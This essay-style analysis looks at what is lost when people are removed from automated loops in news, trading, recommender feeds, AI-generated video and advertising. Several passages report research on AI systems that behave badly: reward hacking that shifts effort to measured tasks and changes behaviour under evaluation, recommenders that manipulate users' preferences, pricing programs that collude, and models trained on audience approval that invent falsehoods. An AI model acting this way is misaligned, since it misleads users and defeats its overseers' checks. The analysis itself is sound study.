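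This guarantee holds only if the system changes the world little between corrections. A firm can therefore lose it without removing anyone, by making the loop ten times faster and checking it as often as before. Neth adds that the person making the corrections must be able to measure every attribute, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. In a less demanding version, the person only has to tell whether things are getting better or worse, and stop the system when they get worse. This won't find the best outcome, but an experienced editor or floor trader might be able to do it.

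### Lost unmeasured work

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system to writing a contract, since both require turning an intention into terms that someone can apply, and part of the intention is lost in the process. A good employee fills in some of what is missing. For example, an editor told to get more clicks will normally understand that they shouldn't make up a story about someone dying.

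The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks shift effort towards those that their employer can measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI systems. Each aspect of the work has a true importance w and, if someone measures it, a reward r. The weight that the worker or system acts on is

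λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured aspect, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the extent to which the measurement, rather than the real purpose of the work, drives behaviour. Suppose a journalist's job consists of writing quickly, which the employer measures, and checking facts, which it doesn't. Let both have an importance of 1, let speed have a reward of 1, and let each improve with the square root of the effort spent on it. The best division of effort is half and half. A journalist with a λ of 0.2 would spend about 39 per cent of their effort on checking, and one with a λ of 0.9 would spend about 1 per cent.

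These values of λ are invented, and there are surely careless journalists and careful programs. But a program trained purely on clicks has no professional pride, so its λ should be high unless its designers have worked to lower it. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. They also expect the unmeasured share of the work to grow as a system takes on more tools, because the handover between any two tools can fail. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, and few firms will expand their testing that fast.

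This work includes refusing, as the editor does in the headline model, and using taste, as when an editor rejects a headline that breaks no rule and would do well. It also draws on local knowledge, which is harder to replace. A local editor may hold back a story about a car crash because they know the victim's parents haven't heard yet, and a trader may hold back an order because the price on the screen looks like a typing mistake. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that a system can avoid side effects only if it understands the value of everything around it relative to its own task, and people who live in the place concerned already have much of that understanding.

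People also filter what gets made, because making things takes effort. Suppose that the worth of article ideas follows the standard bell curve, and that a writer pursues an idea only if it is worth more than the effort of writing it up. If that effort is 1 on the same scale, the writer pursues 16 per cent of their ideas, with an average worth of about 1.5. If a program reduces the effort to zero, the writer pursues half of them and the average worth drops to 0.8. Readers still get every good article they would have had before, but they have to find them among three times as many articles. Polished prose no longer helps them choose, since anyone can produce it.

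The effort of writing is a crude filter, though, because it also stops people who have good ideas but little time, or who write poorly in the language they need. Whether readers are worse off overall without it depends on how well something else, such as a recommender system, sorts what gets written.

There is little direct evidence that firms lose valuable unmeasured work when they remove people. For example, when human review fell at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that were later undone did not rise, though that measure misses many defects.

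### Lost delay

The damage from an error is roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time it takes to detect and stop it. Removing a person can increase both. At the trading desk in the previous section, removing the trader cut the cycle from 5.5 seconds to 0.5. Suppose a bug makes every order lose $100. A trader who approves each order might notice after three orders, or about 16 seconds, when the desk has lost $300. Without the trader, a risk manager has to spot the problem from the overall figures, which takes perhaps five minutes. By then the desk has sent 600 orders and lost $60,000. The rate of loss is 11 times as high and the error lasts about 18 times as long, so the damage is 200 times as great.

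Keeping the loss to $300 would mean stopping the faster desk within a second and a half, which only software could do. The best-known real case is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software.

The formula is only rough, because harm can accelerate, as when falling prices trigger more selling, or stop when nothing is left to damage. The formula also applies to harm that builds up slowly. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a recommender system can't make someone addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps could gradually change what a user wants to raise engagement. The harm per day may be tiny, but it can continue for years if the metric everyone watches is rising.

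The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, is the classic account of why some systems leave no time to intervene. Perrow classified systems by their coupling and their complexity. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly and automatically from the last, with little slack and no easy way to pause. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake can stay in one department for weeks while people sort it out. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear plant, small failures can combine faster than anyone can understand them. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because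 they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

A human approval step loosens the coupling, because the process stops until the person responds. The pause helps even if that person isn't good at spotting errors, because it gives other people time to notice them. A timer would provide the same pause. Perrow doubted that better operators prevent these accidents, because operators in a complex system often can't tell what is happening. Other researchers have replied that some tightly coupled and complex operations, such as flying from aircraft carriers, have good safety records because their crews are well trained.

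A human step can also prolong harm by delaying a system that is removing scams or correcting a mispriced security. Removing that delay is most dangerous when the system acts faster but its errors take just as long to stop. Software can shorten the time to stop an error too, for instance with a loss limit that halts trading automatically.

### Lost variety

Suppose a hundred editors at different newspapers each have a 1 per cent chance of publishing any given false story, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average one of them publishes it, and the chance that more than five do is roughly 1 in 2,000. If a hundred copies of one program with the same error rate replace the editors, the average is still one newspaper per false story. But because the copies all make the same mistakes, 99 out of a hundred false stories appear nowhere and one appears in every newspaper.

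Most real groups lie in between. If each decision-maker's error has variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error among N of them is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

When a group's decisions are averaged, individual errors shrink as the group grows, but shared errors don't. If the correlation between errors is 0.3, the errors of a hundred decision-makers average out only about as well as those of three independent ones. People who read the same news and trained at the same schools also make correlated errors, and they panic together, as in a bank run. So a firm that replaces them with automated systems whose errors are correlated may lose little variety.

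Errors that coincide matter most when harm grows faster than the number of people making them. If ten funds sell a share at once, other investors will probably buy it. If a hundred funds running the same rule all sell, there may be nobody left to buy, and the price collapses even though the rule works well for a fund using it alone. Tsvetkova and colleagues list price spikes and crashes among the effects of automated trading. They also describe machines as more predictable, more persistent and less adaptable than people, so a machine is less likely to abandon a rule halfway through because something looks wrong.

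People can make things worse by following the machines. In one online cryptocurrency market that Tsvetkova and colleagues cite, human traders rushed to buy after a bot bought. Rules can also interact badly even when they are not identical. Pricing programs have learned in simulations to keep prices high without communicating, and in small-market experiments they often colluded more than people did. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues more broadly that several systems can accidentally trigger one another's Goodhart failures, or exploit them deliberately.

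The variety doesn't have to come from people. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that bots acting with a little random noise can help a group stuck on a poor solution, and they want regulators to pay attention to the mix of people and machines in a market. A firm could run several different rules or vary one at random, but it has little reason to do so if one rule scores best, since the benefit of variety goes mostly to everyone else.

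### Is the faulty objective the real cause?

One objection is that the side effects come from rewarding the headline program for the wrong thing, rather than from removing the editor. On this view, the fix is to reward the program for the right thing, and an editor only hides the fault.

In the headline model, with ten thousand drafts and c = 1.5, selecting on clicks without an editor gives a welfare of −1.4, and adding the editor raises it to 2.4. Selecting on welfare itself gives 6.9, and an editor would then have almost nothing to reject. So the objection is right that a better objective improves welfare more than adding an editor does, and that removing the editor does no harm once the objective is right. But the outcome depends on both, because removing the editor while the faulty objective stays in place lowers welfare from 2.4 to −1.4.

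The two remedies also differ in how much they lower the winning headline's click score. The editor reduces it from 5.4 to 4.2, while selecting on welfare reduces it to −1.1, which is worse than a headline picked at random. A publisher that depends on clicks might accept the editor but would not select on welfare, even though welfare is the better objective.

The objection succeeds where designers can write down the right objective. If a program could measure sensationalism as well as the editor does, it could apply the same cut-off at 1 and the editor would not be needed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that this won't work in general. In its model, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a proxy causes catastrophe unless designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what people want. With any smaller amount, the same proxy can still improve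 on the present if the system's capabilities are limited enough. A human step is one such limit, and removing it can make a tolerable objective dangerous even if the objective stays the same.

The objection is weaker for lost delay and lost variety. The trading desk's objective was profit, which correctly reflected its $60,000 loss, but measuring the loss didn't stop the next order. The desk's bad orders may also have moved prices for other investors. A perfect objective would have to include those effects, and the desk would still need someone or something to halt the software when it failed to do what the objective rewards.

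## Recommender systems: automating the choice and the making of content

Social media platforms are automating three human jobs. Software already chooses what each person sees, as an editor does at a newspaper, and it has begun to take over some of the tuning that engineers do to keep it working well. Programs that generate video may eventually replace some of the people who make it. There is weaker evidence about automated making of content than about automated choice. Researchers have run large experiments on how feeds choose posts, but the most detailed study of a model that learned to write posts for an audience used simulated readers.

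### Choosing what each person sees

A newspaper editor chooses the same front page for all readers. The first Facebook and Twitter feeds had no editor, because users picked which accounts to follow and saw what those accounts posted. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, platforms then added resharing, which let a post travel far beyond its author's followers, and later moved towards choosing posts by each user's predicted interest, whoever wrote them. TikTok's main feed does this for almost every post, while YouTube still mixes in videos from channels that the user subscribes to.

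A feed has to load almost instantly, so the software can't examine every available video for every user. It works in stages instead:

1. Several quick methods retrieve candidates, such as new posts from accounts the user follows or videos similar to one they just finished. This might cut millions of items to a thousand.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how this user would react to each candidate, for example how likely they are to like it or how long they would watch.
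3. The software combines these predictions into a single score for each candidate and sorts by it.
4. The platform logs what the user actually does and uses the logs to train the next version of the model.

The score is usually a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted chance of one reaction and each w is the weight the platform gives it. Twitter published its weights in 2023. A like counted for 0.5, a repost for 1, a reply for 13.5 and a report to the moderators for −369. Suppose a user has a 10 per cent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.12 on those two reactions. A provocative political post with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply scores 0.29, so it goes higher in the feed even though the user is less than half as likely to like it.

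The large negative weight reverses that order, putting the photo above the political post, if there is more than about one chance in 2,100 that the user will report the post. Designers can therefore build some of an editor's refusals into the score, but only for things that users report.

Other platforms weight different reactions. According to the Knight essay, Facebook has combined likes, other reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube has ranked by expected watch time, so an ignored video counts as zero and one abandoned after a minute counts as a minute. TikTok seems to give a lot of weight to whether people watch to the end.

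These are all forms of engagement, and the platforms know that engagement is a proxy. They use it because it gives them feedback on every post, whereas they have no good way to tell how the choice of a single post affects whether the user is still there next year.

Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, spread across the site. This was a case of Goodhart's law. The automated loop could not have corrected the problem alone, because the thumbnails scored well on the measure it was using. People had to notice the problem and change the measure to watch time. Measures based on viewing also cause distortions. TikTok dropped its limit on video length, yet videos under 15 seconds continued to dominate the platform, possibly because viewers are more likely to finish them.

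YouTube later tried to account for the longer-term effects of its recommendations. Ranking by the predicted reaction treats each recommendation separately, whereas reinforcement learning trains software on the rewards that follow over a longer period, so it can favour a video that leads to more viewing afterwards. In 2019 Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described such a system, which chose among millions of YouTube videos. Chen told a conference that it was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had raised views by nearly 1 per cent, the *New York Times* reported.

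There is disagreement about how much planning such a system does. In the discussion under Vendrov and Nixon's essay, one of them argued that recommenders trained this way can carry out complex new sequences of actions towards an objective. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that most recommenders are better described as repeating what worked before. If Shah is right, a recommender could still lead users gradually towards compulsive viewing, but only through sequences of recommendations that had already worked on other users.

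### Does ranking by engagement harm users?

Because of Shah's comments, the essay now also acknowledges that its evidence of harm was weak. It had supported its claims of harm with four links: two to news articles, one to a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one about phones and cognitive capacity, where Shah pointed out that email could just as easily be to blame. A commenter who worked on Netflix's recommender raised a more basic problem, which was that it wasn't clear how anyone would measure whether a recommender served users' interests, even though users would certainly prefer Netflix's recommendations to random ones. Another commenter suggested asking whether the user is better off because the system exists, and mentioned trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to more viewing than intended.

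In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked about 800 Twitter users to rate both the posts that Twitter's software had chosen for them and the newest posts from the accounts they followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2025). Among political posts, 62 per cent of those the software chose expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the newest posts. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46 per cent of the software's choices and 38 per cent of the newest posts. Users slightly preferred the software's choices overall, but did not prefer its political choices.

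That pattern resembles the headline model in the previous section, where whether selecting on clicks helps readers depends on c, the harm from sensationalism relative to the value of quality. On Twitter, c may have been below 1 for most posts and around 1 or higher for political ones. The comparison is loose, since what people say they prefer isn't the same as what is good for them.

An audit shows what people see, but experiments are needed to find out whether it changes them. The largest took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, with the cooperation of their owner, Meta. Among more than 40,000 consenting users, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved a random selection to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with those who kept the normal feed. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, about a fifth less on Facebook.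 They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes and knowledge did not measurably change. In a companion experiment, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the share of posts that Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on polarisation either.

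Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Facebook had temporarily changed its ranking during the study to reduce misinformation around the election. The normal feed in the experiment may therefore have been better than the one people usually got.

Other results are mixed. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) made the recommendations on an imitation of YouTube more politically slanted and found limited effects on people's opinions, at least in the short term. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension during the 2024 US election campaign to move posts hostile to political opponents up or down in the X feeds of about 1,250 people. After ten days, people's feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer if the hostile posts had been moved down and colder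 if they had been moved up.

The most striking positive result also comes from X, formerly Twitter. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), by Germain Gauthier and colleagues, reports a 2023 experiment in which about 5,000 US users had either the ranked or the time-ordered feed for seven weeks. Switching people from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one increased their engagement and moved some of their political opinions to the right. Switching people from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one had no comparable effect, probably because the ranked feed had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they continued to follow after the switch. Neither change affected how much people disliked the other party.

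Given that asymmetry, an experiment like the Facebook one can find no effect from switching ranking off even if ranking had one earlier, because the accounts people follow already reflect it. Switching one user's feed also leaves everyone else's unchanged. The Knight essay notes that US politicians learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. A user with a time-ordered feed would still see those posts.

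The experiments give good evidence that ranking by engagement raises engagement and changes what people see. They give much weaker evidence that it changes political attitudes, and most of the effects are small or absent. Fewer experiments have tested whether it harms sleep, concentration or relationships. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid people to stay off Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and the participants' reported emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations. This average effect is small, whatever part of it came from the ranking.

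None of these studies compares software with a human editor, so they can't show what an editor would have prevented. Some compare the software with a time-ordered feed, which also has no editor and showed Facebook users more content from untrustworthy sources. The others changed what the software showed or, in Allcott's case, paid people to leave Facebook.

### Tuning the system

Engineers still choose many of the settings around a ranking model, such as how many candidates each retrieval method may contribute. They form a hunch, test it on a random group of users in an A/B experiment, keep what works and start again. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a team at Meta, describes this process as limited by engineering effort. Each test covers only a few of the possible settings, and settings that nobody revisits become outdated as users and content change.

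CORAL puts a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, in the engineer's place for some of this work. The operator chooses an objective and a budget. If s is a complete set of settings, J the engagement it produces, c its running cost and B the budget, then in each cycle t the system looks for the settings that

maximise Jₜ(s) subject to cₜ(s) ≤ B

The subscript is there because the best settings change over time. An arrangement that was best in March may be poor by June even if nobody has altered it, so the aim is to stay close to the best settings over many cycles.

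Each cycle lasts three days. Conventional software summarises how each part of the recommender is performing and estimates the effect of the last change. The language model receives these figures and a record of its decisions and their results from the last three cycles. It then proposes an adjustment for each part, with a short reason and a level of confidence. If the proposal is over budget, a separate optimiser replaces it with the closest one within budget. The new settings then go live, and their measured effect becomes part of the record. The language model is never retrained, so any improvement comes from the record it receives.

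Azhar and colleagues tested this on two of the company's services. On a video service, CORAL divided a fixed retrieval budget among several sources of candidates. Its first proposal slightly increased watch time but did not significantly change the number of viewing sessions. The second shifted the budget too aggressively and had no significant effect. After several more cycles, CORAL reached an allocation that raised sessions by 0.16 per cent and watch time by 0.15 per cent, at no extra serving cost, in an experiment with millions of users. Using separate allocations for different groups of users raised sessions by 0.23 per cent among new users with little viewing history.

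On the other service, CORAL set how much computing to spend on each group of users. In the first round, it saved millions of dollars a year. In the second round, it extended the same change to more groups, and the savings grew by 44 per cent with no statistically significant change in engagement.

The engagement gains look tiny, though on a service with a billion sessions a day, 0.16 per cent would be 1.6 million more sessions. On the video service, each cycle took about ten calls to the language model, and Azhar and colleagues estimate that an entire deployment cost tens of dollars. They also estimate that a tuning cycle now takes a few days instead of several engineer-weeks. Further automation can't shorten it much, because users need time to react. The researchers guessed that an effect takes three days to show up.

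It's less clear how much of the gain comes from the language model. Engineers typically set the retrieval budgets by hand and seldom revised them, so an engineer who had spent a few weeks adjusting them might have found some of the same improvements. Azhar and colleagues don't compare the model's results with what such an engineer could achieve, or with those of a simpler program that adjusts the budgets automatically. All the evidence also comes from the company that built the system, and it covers only one type of decision.

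In the terms used earlier, the engineer has moved from in the loop to on the loop. CORAL applies its changes directly while a person monitors them, and the plan is for automated limits to replace more of this supervision as confidence grows. The limits include bounds on how far a setting can move at once and checks that settings are valid. They would probably stop a runaway error like the one that lost the trading desk $60,000 in the previous section's example.

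They would be less useful against a bad objective. CORAL works from aggregate figures, such as how many of a source's videos turn into engaged views. A source full of gripping but false health advice could have excellent figures, and CORAL would then tend to give it more of the budget. People fixed YouTube's clickbait problem in 2012 by changing the objective, which CORAL cannot do.

An engineer adjusting retrieval budgets might also have missed the health videos, since they would mostly look at the same figures. Removing people from this step may therefore lose very little unmeasured work. The published results aren't enough to tell whether this is so, because they measure engagement and cost but not what the extra sessions consisted of or whether users were glad of them.

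### Making the videos

In 2022 Sam Lessin, a former Facebook executive, described five steps in the history of entertainment, the last of which removes the human creator. Belshaw's *Lessin's five steps and the coming AI apocalypse* quotes the description from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Celebrity magazines came first, and then posts from people's friends displaced them. Professional "friends" such as the Kardashians displaced real ones, and were then displaced by "algorithmic everyone", a feed that can pick a video by any stranger. Lessin expected content made purely by AI to displace this in the end.

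Lessin also described a man who complained that Facebook had recommended a crass video and concluded that the ranking must be broken. Lessin thought the ranking was probably fine, because the man would have enjoyed the video but didn't want to be the sort of person who clicks on it. When a feed plays videos automatically, viewers don't have to click, so their embarrassment no longer acts as a small human check on the loop.

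Meta and OpenAI both launched feeds of short AI-generated videos in September 2025. Meta's feed, Vibes, was part of its Meta AI app. A few days later, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a new video model and an app called Sora, which looked like TikTok, but its users made the videos by typing descriptions and could scan their own faces to appear in them. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), the app was meant to capture some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract.

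Sora lasted about six months. OpenAI announced its closure on 24 March 2026 and shut it down on 26 April. Monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to 1.1 million in February, according to estimates from the research firm Appfigures cited in iAfrica's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Social App After Six Months*. Users spent an estimated $2.1 million in the app over its lifetime.

This is weaker evidence against Lessin's forecast than it seems. Downloads measure how many people tried the app, but are a poor measure of how long those who stayed spent watching. OpenAI gave no reason when it announced the closure. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sora used too much computing power. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* describes the closure as part of cuts to side projects that used a lot of server capacity, and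 reports that OpenAI may bring the app back.

The cost of generating videos is a serious problem for the idea that removing creators makes a feed more effective. People who upload to TikTok supply their own phones and time, and the platform shares income with some of them only once they attract viewers. A company that generates the videos pays for all of them, including those that nobody watches. For the change to pay off, a generated feed would have to hold attention considerably better than a human one, or generation would have to become much cheaper.

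Sora didn't fully remove the creator. Its users no longer needed a camera or actors, but they still decided what to make, and much of the trouble came from those decisions. People made deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. and Robin Williams, and both men's daughters publicly asked them to stop. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures only after families and an actors' union complained. Previously, the effort of staging such videos had prevented most of them from being made, just as the effort of writing filters out poor articles.

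Generated videos have also spread through ordinary feeds. In late 2025 Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and found that 104 of the first 500 short videos it was shown, about one in five, were AI-generated. One new account is a small sample, and the count measures what YouTube recommended, not the share of uploads. Kapwing also examined 15,000 of the most popular channels worldwide and found that 278 consisted entirely of low-quality AI material.

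Platforms have responded with limits far weaker than a ban. In July 2025, YouTube clarified that mass-produced, repetitive videos can't earn advertising income, whether or not AI made them. That November, TikTok announced a setting that lets users see less AI-generated material, and said it had labelled more than 1.3 billion AI-generated videos. In a January 2026 letter, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, promised to reduce the spread of low-quality AI content and also announced a tool for making short videos with an AI version of oneself.

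### Was there already enough to watch?

Feeds were never short of material, which is one reason to doubt that generated videos will change much. YouTube said in 2019 that people uploaded more than 500 hours of video every minute, so one day's uploads would take about 82 years to watch. Even in 2016, when Instagram feeds came mainly from accounts that users had chosen to follow, the average user saw only 30 per cent of their own feed.

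The earlier bell-curve model of drafts supports this objection, because going from a million videos to ten million raises the expected quality of the best one by less than half a standard deviation. Someone who likes football gains almost nothing from another million football clips.

The objection is weaker for narrow tastes. If only a hundred Estonian-language videos exist about repairing a particular accordion, having ten times as many would improve the best one by about 0.7 standard deviations. Individual uploaders also still benefit from uploading as many videos as possible, even if the platform as a whole doesn't need them, because a few hits get most of the views and nobody can predict which videos will be hits. The Knight essay cites a study in which the most viewed video on a TikTok account had on average 64 times as many views as the account's median video.

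More importantly, a generator could change the typical video as well as add more videos. A recommender that chooses among human videos can reward what works, but similar videos appear only after creators notice and imitate it. A generator could be retrained directly on viewers' reactions. Karpathy's prediction that generated video will be a far better optimiser is based on this mechanism. Sora and Vibes were not public tests of it, because people wrote the descriptions, but one experiment does something similar with text.

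### Training a model on its audience

The experiment is from El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which is also listed in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They trained two small, freely available language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each setting had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

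Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 invented people, using a different biography for each. The model in training wrote two messages for every item. Each audience member wrote down their thoughts on both messages and picked one.

El and Zou trained the model on the audience's responses in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular message and trained the model to produce more like the one the majority preferred. In text feedback, the model also learns to predict the thoughts each of the 20 people wrote down, which should help it work out which part of a message they liked. Text feedback did slightly better on average.

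They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on the test items. A model that hadn't improved would win half of the audience's choices. After text feedback, Qwen won 57.5 per cent in social media, 53.0 per cent in elections and 50.5 per cent in sales, and Llama won 52.4, 54.9 and 55.9 per cent. The "7.5% engagement boost" in the paper's summary is Qwen's 57.5 per cent in social media minus 50, not an increase in time spent reading.

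Finally, a larger model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and flagged harmful ones. The table gives the share it flagged before training and after text feedback.

| Flagged messages | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
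| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media: encourages unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

Results got worse in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models were instructed to remain truthful. The falsehoods were often minor. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and the trained model wrote 80. A pitch described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention.

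The best-known result is that disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 per cent, from about 17 to 49 flagged posts out of 1,024. The increase hardly varied when GPT-4o judged the posts three times. But Llama's disinformation fell by 29 per cent in the same setting, while it too became more popular with the audience. Llama's rate before training was also higher than Qwen's after training, so the choice of model affected the disinformation rate more than the training did.

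The sales result is much weaker. Llama's misrepresentations rose by 14 per cent, which is three or four extra pitches out of 1,024. Three rounds of judging the same model before training gave rates from 1.8 to 2.5 per cent, so a difference of that size could easily be noise. In their summary, El and Zou pair the 14 per cent with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 per cent. They also combine election results from different models and training methods. The 4.9 per cent gain in votes came from Llama with text feedback, while the rises of 22.3 per cent in disinformation and 12.5 per cent in populism came from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. In the Llama run, disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent and populism by 8.5 per cent.

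El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar details instead of biographies. The trained models were again more popular, and populism and misrepresentation again rose, by an average of 19 and 18 per cent. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Qwen's social media disinformation rose by 77 per cent with text feedback but fell by 12 per cent with rejection fine-tuning. The harm seems to depend a good deal on the audience and how the model learns from it.

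The measurements are also open to doubt. People checked GPT-4o's judgements on only 20 messages for each type of harm. They mostly agreed with it, but the sample is too small to show how often it wrongly flags a truthful post, which matters when it flags fewer than 5 per cent of posts. Repeating the judging also doesn't show how much the results would vary if El and Zou trained the models again.

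The simulated audience probably matters most, because its members saw only the two messages, without the article or product description behind them, and so couldn't catch an invented detail. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may recognise fabrication and punish it. Real buyers can return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. But most people who scroll past a post about a bombing won't look up the death toll, so the simulation may be fairly realistic for news.

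One test used real people, who compared pairs of product descriptions and preferred the one from the trained Llama in 520 of 925 cases. That is 56.2 per cent, close to the 55.9 per cent in the simulation. This is good evidence that a model can learn to please people by practising on simulated ones. However, the test covered only sales, and it measured the gain in appeal, not whether people would accept the false claims once they knew about them.

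The experiment supports the idea that optimising a message for its audience can make it less truthful even when nobody asks for lies. It is weaker evidence about the effects of removing people, because it includes no human writers or editor. Human copywriters whose pay depended on sales might become less truthful too. But a copywriter knows when they are inventing a detail such as the silicone, and may refuse, while an editor with the original article could correct 80 deaths to 78 in a few seconds.

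OpenAI's service automatically rejected the election data when El and Zou tried to use it to train a commercial model. They found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement.

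## Advertising and streaming: automating how attention is turned into money

Platforms turn attention into money mainly by selling it to advertisers or by charging subscribers. Meta gets nearly all its income from advertising. Music services such as Spotify and Deezer rely more on subscriptions and pass much of the money to the owners of the songs people play. Software now does much of the work in both businesses, including work no sales team could do, such as pricing every advertisement separately for every viewer. It has also made some kinds of fraud cheaper.

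### The steps of a campaign

In a typical advertising campaign, someone sets a goal, makes the text and images, chooses an audience, decides what to bid for a chance to reach it, divides the budget and measures the results. Advertisers on Facebook used to do most of this themselves. Meta's chief executive recalls in Stripe's *A conversation with Mark Zuckerberg* that they had to come up with their own advertisements, know who their customers were and do much of the measurement. Running campaigns this way could take a large staff. In *What I Learned Spending Thousands on Meta Ads*, Sobrado (2026) describes previously working at a financial technology firm with dozens of designers and dozens of developers working on its marketing.

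Meta's automated tools go by the name Advantage+. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Advantage+*, lists what the advertiser still supplies: an objective, a budget, a country and a set of materials. The work now divides roughly like this:

| Step | Who used to do it | Who or what does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Advertiser | Advertiser |
| Text and images | Copywriters and designers | Advertiser supplies material, software makes and tests versions |
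| Audience | Advertiser or agency, by age, sex and place | Software, from predicted responses |
| Bid | Media buyer | Software, separately for each viewer |
| Budget | Advertiser set the total and divided it up | Advertiser sets the total, software divides it up |
| Measurement | Analysts | Software, which reports to the advertiser |

Setting the goal can be hard for a new business. Sobrado spent about $1,700 on Meta advertisements in the first month of selling an app that turns running routes into posters, and has made about $200 in sales so far. Meta says its software needs about 50 recorded events a week to learn who is interested, but a new business doesn't make that many sales. Sobrado therefore set the software to look for people who would take earlier steps, such as creating an account, and gave each step a monetary value. If the value for creating an account is too high, the software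 will find many people who sign up but never buy a poster.

Automated measurement can also credit an advertisement with sales that would have happened without it. Suppose 1,000 people see an advertisement for running shoes and 30 buy a pair, but 25 of them were about to buy anyway. The advertisement produced only five sales. Software trained to find buyers will be good at finding those 25, and an advertiser who only reads the total can't tell them from the other five. A careful analyst would hide the advertisement from a random group of similar people and compare how often each group buys. Software can run that test as well, but only if someone asks for it.

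### How the auction works

Each time someone opens Facebook, Meta has tens of millions of advertisements it could show. AdExchanger's *Meta Has A New Ad Ranking System Built On LLMs* describes a process much like a feed's, with a shortlist and then a ranking. Auctions of this kind rank advertisements by what the platform can expect to earn. In the simplest version,

score = bid × predicted chance of a response

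Suppose a bookshop offers $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 2 per cent of people like this user will click. A thousand views are worth $20 to the platform. A watch seller offers only 50 cents per click, but the platform predicts a click rate of 5 per cent, so a thousand views are worth $25 and the watch seller wins. In a common design, the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up, which here is $20 per thousand views, or 40 cents for each of the 50 expected clicks. Real auctions usually include other terms, such as a rating of the advertisement's quality.

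Meta says it now scores more than a billion advertisements a second. A person scoring one a second would need about 32 years to score a billion, so the media buyer can't approve these decisions one at a time and can only set limits in advance. According to Meta, improvements to its ranking increased clicks by 8.3 per cent and conversions (purchases and similar results) by 15.7 per cent on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Those gains came from replacing older software with better software, so they show little about the effect of removing people.

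### Meta's plan to automate the rest

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, from spring 2025, Zuckerberg described the advertising system Meta was working towards. A business would state its objective, say what it would pay for each result and connect its bank account. It would not have to supply creative material, choose a target audience or measure anything beyond reading the results. Meta had automated measurement first and then targeting, and it discouraged businesses from restricting their audience because it believed it could find interested people better than they could. The text and images were the main part left to automate, though Zuckerberg said that businesses could still make suggestions.

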